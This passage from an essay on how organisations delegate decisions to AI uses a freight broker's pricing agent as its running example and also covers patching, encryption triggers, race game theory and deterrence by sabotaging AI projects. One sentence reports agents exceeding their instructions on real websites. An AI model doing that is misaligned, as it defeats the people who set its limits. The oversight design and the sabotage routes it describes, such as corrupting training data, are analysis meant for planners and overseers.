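Repricing meets most of these conditions. The broker learns within hours whether a customer accepts a quote, it can cap each price change, and it can restore yesterday's prices if something goes wrong. The pricing manager can be accountable if the agent keeps a log and the manager can switch the agent off.

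The objective is harder to state. An agent that maximises bookings can succeed by selling below cost, and one that maximises this month's profit may overcharge loyal customers, who later leave. Profit over a full year would be a better objective, but the broker would have to wait a year for each score. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent pursue monthly profit and have a person check each month whether its customers are staying.

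An acquisition meets almost none of these conditions. The broker may buy another company once in ten years, wait several more to learn how it went, and never find out what would have happened otherwise. A bad purchase could bankrupt it. The owners may want dividends while the managers want growth, so they may not agree on the objective. Machine-learning models are good at predicting how the stock market will react to a takeover, but this reaction is only investors' first estimate of the deal's value. An AI system that chose deals by the predicted reaction might choose one that pleases investors at first but leaves the broker with a bad company.

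The AI should at most recommend an acquisition, but it can have more authority over parts of the work. For example, it could sort the target company's 4,000 contracts into routine and unusual ones, because lawyers can check a sample before anyone signs the deal.

None of the four conditions is about how intelligent the AI is. A better model doesn't make acquisitions more frequent or easier to reverse, so its release is a weak reason to give an agent more authority. Better ways of checking decisions in advance, such as realistic simulations, would do more to justify the change.

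### Whether staff will follow an AI strategist

An AI system can also choose a good plan and still fail because the staff don't believe in it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) explores this with a thought experiment in which an AI far more capable than today's serves as a company's chief strategist. The thought experiment starts from an episode of *Star Trek* in which Data, an android officer, takes command of a ship and gives dangerous orders without explaining them. His plan is sound, but a subordinate openly challenges it and accepts it only after seeing it work.

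In Gans's mathematical model, different managers make different decisions. Each decision has a choice that would be best on its own, but the choices also have to fit together. A broker that promises careful handling of fragile goods, for example, shouldn't hire the cheapest carriers. In simplified form, the expected value of a plan is

α × (chance that the choice is right) + γ × (chance that the other decisions fit it),

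where α is the value of a right choice and γ is the value of a good fit. Suppose each is worth $1 million to the broker. An AI strategist picks the right plan 80 percent of the time, but the managers distrust it and fall into line only 40 percent of the time. Its plans are worth $1.2 million on average. A human director who is right 60 percent of the time and gets the managers to cooperate 90 percent of the time is worth $1.5 million.

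Formal authority can make up for a lack of trust. If the AI controls the choice of carriers, the sales staff can rely on its announced choice even if they think it is wrong. When the staff already trust the AI, that control adds little. Gans therefore concludes that AI needs formal authority least where its analysis is best, because managers in those areas can see for themselves that its forecasts work.

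This conclusion depends on Gans's assumption that AI is better at analysis and people are better at winning agreement. Language models now write persuasively, so the staff may trust an AI strategist too much rather than too little. The broker should want its staff's trust to depend on the AI's record rather than on how well it writes its explanations.

The delegation ladder gives an AI system authority after it has built that record. Gans suggests that where data exist but people still disagree, a firm might instead give the AI formal control early, under human oversight, so that it can prove itself. This has some merit, because the broker cannot learn how customers would respond to the agent's prices until some customers see them. But it can start with a randomly chosen twentieth of its customers. If the staff still distrust the agent, they may keep their own price lists or quietly steer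 important customers away from it. The broker should ask them why before it overrules them, because they may have noticed a fault.

### The case for human judgement

Mari Sako, a management scholar, doubts that strategy is mainly analysis. In the debate published alongside *Can AI Do Strategy?*, she compares strategists to other professionals, whose work consists of diagnosis, inference and treatment. In an acquisition, diagnosis means collecting financial facts, inference means reasoning about them, and treatment means settling on a deal and carrying it out. Sako expects AI to do much of the diagnosis but thinks treatment is the hardest part to automate, because it depends on the particular situation and on experience that nobody has written down.

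Somebody also has to define the problem before the diagnosis starts. The broker might ask an AI system which competitor to buy and get an excellent answer, when its real problem is that its best customers are leaving, which an acquisition won't fix.

Part of Sako's argument could weaken as AI improves. She says strategy is hard for AI to learn because there is no simple link between an action and a measurable result, but better simulations might provide one. Her other argument is about whether people want AI to make a decision, so it would still hold even if AI became able to make it. Aaron Chatterji, another contributor, adds that people will want a human to be accountable when a strategy fails, though that person must also be able to refuse a recommendation.

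How an AI adviser presents its advice can make that advice easier to refuse. James Evans describes experiments in which people who received a single, credible-sounding recommendation felt confident but were bad at telling true information from false. They did better when two AI systems argued in front of them, one on each side of their opinion. Before an acquisition, the broker's directors could ask one system to argue for the deal and another to argue against it.

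### Whether the faster side wins

Organisations may feel forced to delegate even where it is risky, because their competitors act faster. The best-known theory of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military thinker. He described fighting as a repeated loop in which each side observes the situation, orients itself, decides and acts. Orienting means using experience and other knowledge to interpret the observations. A side that gets through the loop faster can change the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change, so the opponent's picture of events becomes more and more wrong.

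AI could make this loop much faster. A United Nations University article says that adaptive algorithms now cut decisions that took people hours of deliberation to seconds or less. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that moving first with AI agents will be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare", but the evidence from existing contests is more mixed.

Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 jets shot down many more MiG-15s than they lost. The MiG could climb faster, but the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and could switch more quickly from one manoeuvre to another. The case is weak evidence about the effect of speed alone, because many of the American pilots were also better trained than their opponents, and later estimates of their kill ratio are much lower than the wartime claims.

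Stock markets provide better evidence. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several traders tried to trade at the same out-of-date price. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won more than 80 percent of the races. Speed decides these races because every trader already knows what to do and only the first to arrive gets the trade.

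In ordinary commerce, the slower side can do better than this. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five online retailers, some of which could change prices every hour and others only once a week. The fastest retailers responded quickly to the others' price changes and charged less. In the economists' model, a slow retailer has little reason to cut its prices, because it knows a fast one will undercut it at once. Both can therefore earn more than if they were equally fast. A broker with slower pricing would probably lose some sales, but spending heavily to catch up might leave it worse off.

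Speed also doesn't help a side that has misunderstood the situation, and Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop. If a competitor cuts its prices for a week to fill empty trucks, and the broker's agent mistakes this for the start of a price war, a faster agent will only start a real one sooner.

### Strategy at machine speed

Mazarr expects that if governments' AI agents mostly play against one another, they will trade dozens of moves a day as they probe for an advantage. Even agents that recognise the risk of escalation may be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Leaders might not step in, partly because people readily let a machine take over thinking that is tiring and uncertain.

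Mazarr's anecdotal evidence comes from giving a few scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, having them respond to one another's moves, and asking them to discuss the lessons. The discussions may be weaker evidence than the moves, because a model asked about escalation can repeat what people have written about arms races. Payne's simulated nuclear crises also escalated, but their rules rewarded escalation.

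The danger that AI will leave too little time for diplomacy is greatest where the moves are electronic, as in cyberattacks and finance. The Cipher Brief, a security publication, warns that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. That seems too general, because ships and soldiers still take days to move, which gives leaders time to talk.

### The flash crash of 2010

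Financial markets have already had a crisis at machine speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day at its lowest point.

According to the American regulators' joint report, an investment firm had started selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

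At 2:45 pm, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause gave buyers time to place orders while the price could not fall further.

Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Trading firms' own systems had detected something strange and paused trading, which protected each firm but left fewer buyers in the market. Some shares sold for a cent. The exchange's pause could help because it stopped everyone at once, whereas when one firm pauses alone, the others keep trading.

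We cannot be sure from one crash that the five-second pause caused the recovery. The causes of the crash are also disputed, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market. Regulators still thought pauses useful enough to introduce them for individual shares within weeks. These pauses, known as circuit breakers, stop trading when prices move too far.

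A circuit breaker can make a panic worse, as China's did in January 2016. Under its rules, a 5 percent fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Once the first limit was reached, investors had a strong reason to sell before the second stopped them from selling. On 7 January, the market hit the second limit within about two minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night. A pause should therefore give people time to reassess without making them afraid of being locked in.

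### Attackers and patches in autumn 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could turn them into an attack. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how this changed in early August 2026, when researchers at the security company Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over computers that run PHP.

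The people who knew about the flaw kept it secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a patch, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. They could work slowly only while attackers didn't know about it. In October, details began to appear on internet forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The PHP team released the patch on 21 October.

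Once a patch is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then exploit it in systems that haven't been updated. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) says Google reported that attackers were using language models to make this comparison. An organisation that once had weeks to install a patch may now have much less time.

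*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that many organisations took their websites offline that day. By the end of October, Whittaker judged that they had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was an emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks can't settle the question, because we would expect it both if the danger was exaggerated and if the precautions worked.

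Patching also did damage. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the internal network the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages was disrupted for three days in November. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after the PHP patches. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in the same month, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report no evidence that these were connected. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, so a slower rollout doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault.

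The broker can compare the costs of speed and delay before it installs a patch. Suppose a successful attack would cost it $500,000 and has a 2 percent chance of happening each day its website stays unpatched. An untested patch has a 10 percent chance of causing a failure that costs $100,000, and a day of testing reduces that chance to 2 percent. Closing the website for a day costs $5,000 in lost bookings.

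| Choice | Expected cost when an attack is likely (2% a day) | Expected cost when an attack is unlikely (0.2% a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch at once | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Test for a day with the website open | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Test for a day with the website closed | $7,000 | $7,000 |

The broker should close the website while it tests the patch if an attack is likely, and keep it open if an attack is unlikely. Within about a day, the October leak made an attack likely for many organisations that had previously been unlikely targets. A fixed rule such as "patch everything within a week" would have been wrong in at least one of those two situations.

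### Authority in advance, loss limits and pauses

An organisation can act quickly without handing over every decision if people make some decisions beforehand. The broker could authorise its night engineer to close the website as soon as a working attack becomes public, without waking a director. The authorisation should state what event allows the action, what the engineer or agent may do, how long it lasts and who can withdraw it. An expiry date matters because conditions change, and people seldom remember to cancel a permission that has caused no trouble.

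A loss limit should allow for the time people need to notice a problem. If the pricing agent books 5 shipments an hour, can underprice each by at most $200 and runs unwatched for 12 hours, it could lose $12,000 overnight. A broker willing to risk only $5,000 can make the agent stop after 25 shipments at unusually low prices. The broker also needs a limit for all its agents together, because ten copies with the same fault could each lose $5,000.

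Any limit on what an agent can book or spend has to be set in the booking or payment system, where the agent cannot change it. Written instructions are not enough, since Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its agents had exceeded their instructions on real websites.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no automatic limit to stop its system when a faulty software installation sent out millions of unintended orders in August 2012. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made the losses worse by removing the new software from the computers where it was working correctly. An alarm should therefore stop the system automatically, and staff should rehearse what happens next. The broker's pricing agent could go back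 to the last price list that a manager approved.

The broker should slow down where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would affect many customers at once, and where another automated system may respond before a person can. A 2 percent price change needs no pause. But if the broker's agent and a competitor's agent have each cut prices five times in an hour, the broker's agent should hold its price until a manager has looked for the cause. The pause has to be long enough for the manager to do this, so five seconds is too short. The broker will lose a few bookings during the pause and should decide beforehand how many it can accept. Otherwise, someone will have a reason to remove the pause on the first busy day.

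Limits that never stop the agent may be too loose. If they stop it every day, staff will learn to approve exceptions without reading them. The broker can test its limits by feeding the agent a false competitor price in a copy of the booking system and measuring how much the broker would have lost before the agent stopped. It should repeat this test before raising a limit, even if the agent has performed well for months, because calm trading doesn't show how the agent will behave in a price war.

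## Choosing plans that hold up when forecasts fail

Limits on an AI agent can cap what the freight broker loses in one bad night. They help less with commitments that last for years, such as dismissing the quoting staff, because the results of those commitments depend on how fast AI improves. Experts disagree about the speed and about how to predict it, so the broker must choose under deep uncertainty. It can look for a plan that does reasonably well under every plausible forecast, and decide in advance what would make it change the plan.

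### Three plans and three futures

Suppose the broker is considering three plans for its quoting and booking work. It could automate nearly all of the work now. It could automate in stages, starting with one office and expanding if the agents do well. Or it could hold off and keep its present staff. Its managers estimate each plan's five-year profit if AI progress is slow, steady or fast. The figures are in units of $100,000, so −20 is a loss of $2 million.

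| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate now | −20 | 40 | 60 |
| Automate in stages | 5 | 35 | 45 |
| Hold off | 15 | 0 | −50 |

Staging isn't the best plan in any column, so a manager who chose the best plan for a single forecast would never pick it. The managers can see its advantage only by comparing the columns.

One way to do this is to calculate each plan's regret, which is how much less it earns in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario. If progress is slow, the best plan is to hold off, which earns 15. Automating now loses 20, so its regret is 15 − (−20) = 35.

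| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate now | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Automate in stages | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Hold off | 0 | 40 | 110 | 110 |

A broker that wants to minimise its largest regret should choose staging, which never falls more than $1.5 million short of the best plan.

The other common approach is expected value, which weights each payoff by its probability. If the three scenarios are equally likely, staging again has the highest average, at 28.3, compared with 26.7 for automating now and −11.7 for holding off. But if slow progress has a 20 percent probability and the other two scenarios have 40 percent each, automating now averages 36 and staging only 33.

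The managers may never agree on the odds, but they can work out which odds would change the decision. Compared with automating now, staging earns 25 more if progress is slow, 5 less if it is steady and 15 less if it is fast. Staging therefore has the higher average if the chance of slow progress is above 37.5 percent, and automating now does if it is below about 17 percent, however the managers split the remaining probability between steady and fast progress. Between those figures, the better of the two plans depends on how likely fast progress is. Holding off is the best plan only for someone at least 78 percent sure that progress will be slow. Two managers who put the chance of slow progress at 5 and 15 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because automating now is the best plan under either estimate.

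### When each rule goes wrong

Minimising regret is too cautious when the broker has good reason to think the bad scenario is unlikely, because the rule ignores probabilities. If slow progress had a 1 percent chance and the other two scenarios were equally likely, staging would still have the smallest maximum regret, but it would earn nearly $1 million less on average than automating now. The rule is also too cautious for small decisions that a company makes many times, such as which shipments to inspect, since the losses and gains tend to average out. They won't average out if the decisions all depend on the same thing, so automating 50 routes with one model is in effect a single large decision.

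Adding a plan that the rule doesn't choose can also change which of the other plans it favours. Suppose a manager proposes borrowing heavily to build an AI booking platform for the whole industry, with payoffs of −80, 20 and 120. The rule doesn't choose this plan, because its largest regret is 95. But the plan raises the best possible result under fast progress from 60 to 120, which increases the largest regret to 60 for automating now and 75 for staging. The rule then favours automating now, although the payoffs of those two plans haven't changed. The broker should therefore leave out any plan it would never carry out.

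Expected value is unreliable when the odds are little more than guesses. In this example, raising the chance of slow progress from a fifth to a third changes the decision, and hardly anyone can forecast AI that precisely. Expected value is also a poor guide when one bad result would bankrupt the company. If the broker has only $1.5 million in reserve, automating now would bankrupt it under slow progress, however high the plan's expected value.

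Regret doesn't fully protect against ruin either, because it treats a missed gain of $1 million the same as a loss of $1 million. The broker should first discard any plan it might not survive. It can then compare the remaining plans by expected value where it has a record to base the odds on, as it might for software update failures, and by regret where it doesn't.

### Methods for finding weak points in a plan

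The managers could use scenario planning to come up with the three futures in the table. They would pick the uncertainties that matter most to the decision, combine them into a few detailed stories about the future, and ask how each plan would do in each story. This takes little more than a few days, but the managers have to be willing to consider unwelcome futures.

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) retells one of its cases. In the early 1980s, Shell was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas markets open to the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet government that might bring this limit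 to an end, and listed people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who worked on Shell's scenarios, and it leaves out how Shell responded when Gorbachev took power. It is good evidence that scenarios can help people notice a change, but not that they made Shell money.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through detailed scenarios gave too much probability to too many of them. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. The broker can use the scenarios to test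 its plans, but it should get its probabilities from people who haven't just read them, and check that those probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Assumption-based planning starts from the existing plan rather than from predictions about the future. Dewar and colleagues developed this five-step method at RAND, an American research organisation, for the US Army.

1. List the assumptions that would force a major change of plan if they were false. The broker's staging plan assumes, for example, that customers will keep asking brokers for quotes.

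2. Find the assumptions that could plausibly fail within the planning period. Customers' own AI agents might start booking trucks directly.

3. Choose signposts, meaning events that would show that an assumption is weakening. One might be a large customer closing its shipping department.

4. Take shaping actions to stop the assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would help. The broker could offer those customers' agents a fast connection to its own booking system.

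5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway. The broker could build up its business in stranded cargo, which an agent would find harder to handle alone.

The first step is the hard part because organisations rarely write down what they take for granted. They need insiders to find these assumptions, but Dewar and colleagues suggest that outsiders may be better at thinking of ways the assumptions could fail.

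Robust decision making uses a computer to look for failures that neither group has thought of. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts run each plan through thousands of simulated futures, identify what the futures where it fails have in common, and then try to fix the plan.

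An early application used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. The analysts kept 1,611 scenarios that all reproduced the history from 1950 to 2000, yet their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination held up best across them. Scenarios that match the same history can diverge widely, so a good fit to past data is not enough to treat a single AI trend as settled.

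The method takes skilled analysts and a usable model, though the broker could do a small version in a spreadsheet by varying the price of AI, its error rate and how quickly customers leave. Neither version can test a plan against dangers that nobody thought to include.

There is little evidence that any of these methods improves results. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years can't either, unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They judged their own method a success because Army planners found it useful, but this is a weak test because people may like a method for making them feel prepared.

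### Plans that change along the way

Adaptive pathways are sequences of actions with points where the planner can switch from one sequence to another. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch researcher on water management, and her colleagues set out the approach in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). The planner commits to some short-term actions and prepares a framework for choosing later ones. The key step is to find the conditions under which the present plan would stop meeting its goals, then work backwards to the date when its replacement must begin.

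For example, the broker's staff might take ten minutes to answer a request for a quote, which is fine for people but too slow for AI agents that book the first good offer. Suppose the broker would start losing money once 30 percent of requests came from such agents, and would need nine months to install a faster system. If the agents' share doubles every D months, the broker must start when the share reaches

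30% × 2^(−9/D).

That is about 11 percent if the doubling time is six months, and under 4 percent if it is three months, a level at which the agents might still look like a curiosity. A broker unsure of the doubling time should prepare for the shorter one if starting early takes few resources.

Most of the experience with adaptive pathways comes from flood defence and water supply. Planners can watch the sea rise over decades, and building dikes doesn't change how fast it rises. But the broker's competitors may respond to the first stage of its plan before it has started the second, so the broker should expect to redraw its pathways more often.

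Real options are a way to price the ability to change course. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. A trial in one office, for example, gives the broker the option to expand. Suppose a trial could reveal which of the three scenarios was coming before the broker had to commit. If the scenarios were equally likely, the broker would earn an average of (15 + 40 + 60)/3, or 38.3, compared with 28.3 for staging. The information is therefore worth at most $1 million. A real trial would reveal less and take time, so the broker should pay less than that for it.

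Such calculations need probabilities, so deep uncertainty weakens them too. They also depend on managers stopping a failing project. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a struggling division if they had chosen it themselves. Someone other than the person who proposed the broker's trial should therefore decide whether to end it.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

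A recent case in cryptography shows how a closely watched forecast can fail for an unexpected reason. Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets and prove their identities. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved "post-quantum" algorithms based on different mathematics.

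According to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, most experts expect someone to build such a machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Organisations set their timetables to match. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google chose 2029. These timetables were based on the assumption that the old algorithms would be safe until quantum computers arrived.

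AI undermined that assumption first. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

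An organisation that watched only the progress of quantum computers would have had no warning. It should have watched for any sign that the algorithms could be broken, because the assumption that nobody could break them can fail in more than one way. This is why Dewar and colleagues recommend several signposts for each assumption.

The announcements were also hard to act on because the government did not name the affected algorithms, so the public had to rely on hints (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main families of public-key algorithms were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems.

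Outsiders could still learn from the two AI companies, which knew the details and chose to compress years of work into months. But those companies are also unusually attractive targets for spies, so a freight broker need not copy their deadline.

The replacements may not last for ever either. On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, and outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use, but it became somewhat less confident in the standards' long-term security. An organisation should therefore buy systems that let it change the algorithm without replacing everything else. Specialists call this crypto-agility. It is a real option, since the organisation pays a little now to be able to switch cheaply later.

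### Writing a trigger

A signpost is something to watch, while a trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a prepared change of plan. The broker can't write triggers for encryption until it has listed where it uses the old algorithms, how long each replacement would take, and which equipment nobody can update. The NSA's guidance includes the same steps. Suppliers may do much of the work. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, promised to help organisations make the switch.

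The broker's triggers might look like this.

| Event | Prepared response | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The web host offers post-quantum encryption | Try it on a twentieth of visitors, then on everyone within 30 days if nothing breaks | Head of IT |
| NIST sets a date for withdrawing an algorithm the broker uses | Order replacements within 60 days and finish six months before the date | Operations director |
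| NIST tells businesses to stop using an algorithm at once, or researchers publish a working attack on it | Switch to the tested replacement within a day, and disconnect systems that can't switch | Engineer on duty |

The first response is cheap and easy to reverse, so the broker can start it on weak evidence. The last could stop bookings for a day, so it needs much stronger evidence. Each owner needs a deputy, an approved budget and permission to act without a meeting. The broker's staff cannot judge cryptographic research, so the web host or a trade association may have to watch for the event. Whoever does so must notify a named person at the broker.

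Triggers fail in three common ways. Some are too vague. Two managers who read the December announcements could have disagreed about whether the trigger "if our encryption becomes unsafe" had been met. The broker can test its wording by giving both managers the same old news reports and asking whether the trigger should have gone off. Dewar and colleagues had the same difficulty finding a sign that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and decided that even seven interventions in a row would not settle it. They also warn that opponents may send false signals. A competitor's boast about its AI is therefore a poor trigger. The prices it actually charges are a better one, because faking them would cost it money.

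Other triggers arrive too late. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read once they can break the encryption. If the broker's contracts must stay secret for seven years and switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes two, the broker has to start nine years before anyone can break the old algorithms. If it waits for a published attack, it can protect future messages but not the ones already copied. The NSA also warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so the broker shouldn't wait for a trigger before changing what it buys.

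A clear and timely warning is useless if nobody can respond to it. GAO checked 24 federal agencies for three kinds of preparation, and none had fully completed them. The causes included too little expertise, no process for listing vulnerable systems or finding the money, and no plans for testing. GAO had given the government a restricted version of its report, with 89 recommendations, in September 2025, so some agencies may have done more since. In June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to switch to quantum-proof encryption in phases and submit a plan (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). An agency that doesn't know which of its systems use the old algorithms will struggle to write that plan.

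To make a trigger harder to ignore, the broker can have the response start automatically unless a director objects in writing within a week. It should also rehearse the response once a year and rewrite any trigger that repeatedly gives false alarms.

The case for automating in stages depends on this discipline. Staging earns 45 under fast progress only if the broker expands once the agents prove good enough. If the owner of that trigger hesitates and the payoff drops below 25, staging's largest regret rises above 35. By the same rule, the broker should then have automated everything at the start.

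## Deterring, agreeing and bargaining

A hedge limits the damage from a bad outcome but doesn't make the outcome less likely. An AI developer that slows down to test its models gains little safety if a competitor releases an untested one. A government that can't build the most advanced AI is still affected by whatever another government builds. Planners in this position can threaten their rivals, make agreements with them, or deny them what they need. If the rival is an AI system, they may be able to bargain with it directly.

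### The race as a game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual argument for racing as a table. Two developers or countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B has the same incentives, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

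Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers make racing look too good. A race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, so they cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. The winner might not dominate its rivals, because they can steal or copy its models, so they also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is only narrowly true, because with their numbers racing is still never worse than holding back. The game changes substantially if the payoff for racing alone falls below the payoff for holding back together, for example to 2.

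| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should hold back if B holds back, and race if B races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this kind of coordination game a trust dilemma, and argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) is dangerous enough to be one.

The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game, A needs enough confidence that B will hold back. If B holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one half. Inspections that catch cheating early would make A more confident and reduce A's loss if B cheats. If they raised A's worst payoff from 0 to 0.5, p would only need to be above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by cheating even if it were certain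 that B would hold back, so only penalties or rewards that change the payoffs can help.

A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination game may sign a treaty that its rival breaks. The opposite mistake can do just as much harm, since a crash programme may lead a rival that would have held back to believe the race has begun.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and finds that the type of game they face depends largely on how bad each thinks losing control of AI would be, and on how far ahead one of them is. If both think it would be terrible, both pause without needing to trust each other. If neither is worried enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may face a coordination game, or the leader may pause while the other state races to overtake it. The researchers think rising concern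 about AI is making a pause more likely. But much of their evidence for that concern comes from scientists and opinion polls, and the people who would decide whether to race may see the risk differently.

Self-interest may not lead companies to slow down until the risk of disaster is high. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, there is also a stable outcome in which the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. When the risk is high, pausing is still stable but racing no longer is.

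Their equations give a rough idea of what counts as high. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms earn more by racing for ever than by keeping pace with safety research unless the yearly risk of disaster exceeds

(profit growth when both race) × (1 − g),

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, the threshold is 5 percent a year. Over a decade, that adds up to a risk of about 40 percent. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down sooner.

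Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would break a voluntary pause, and it relies on threats between states instead. A state that built superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so its rivals would have a reason to wreck the project in either case. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

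A rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading states are already in this position. They argue that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

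They also want states to keep the arrangement stable. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Similarly, states would make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and open them to inspection.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. The second is that China will then attack, delaying American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent.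 They are one analyst's guesses, but even 80 percent for each claim would give only about 51 percent for all three.

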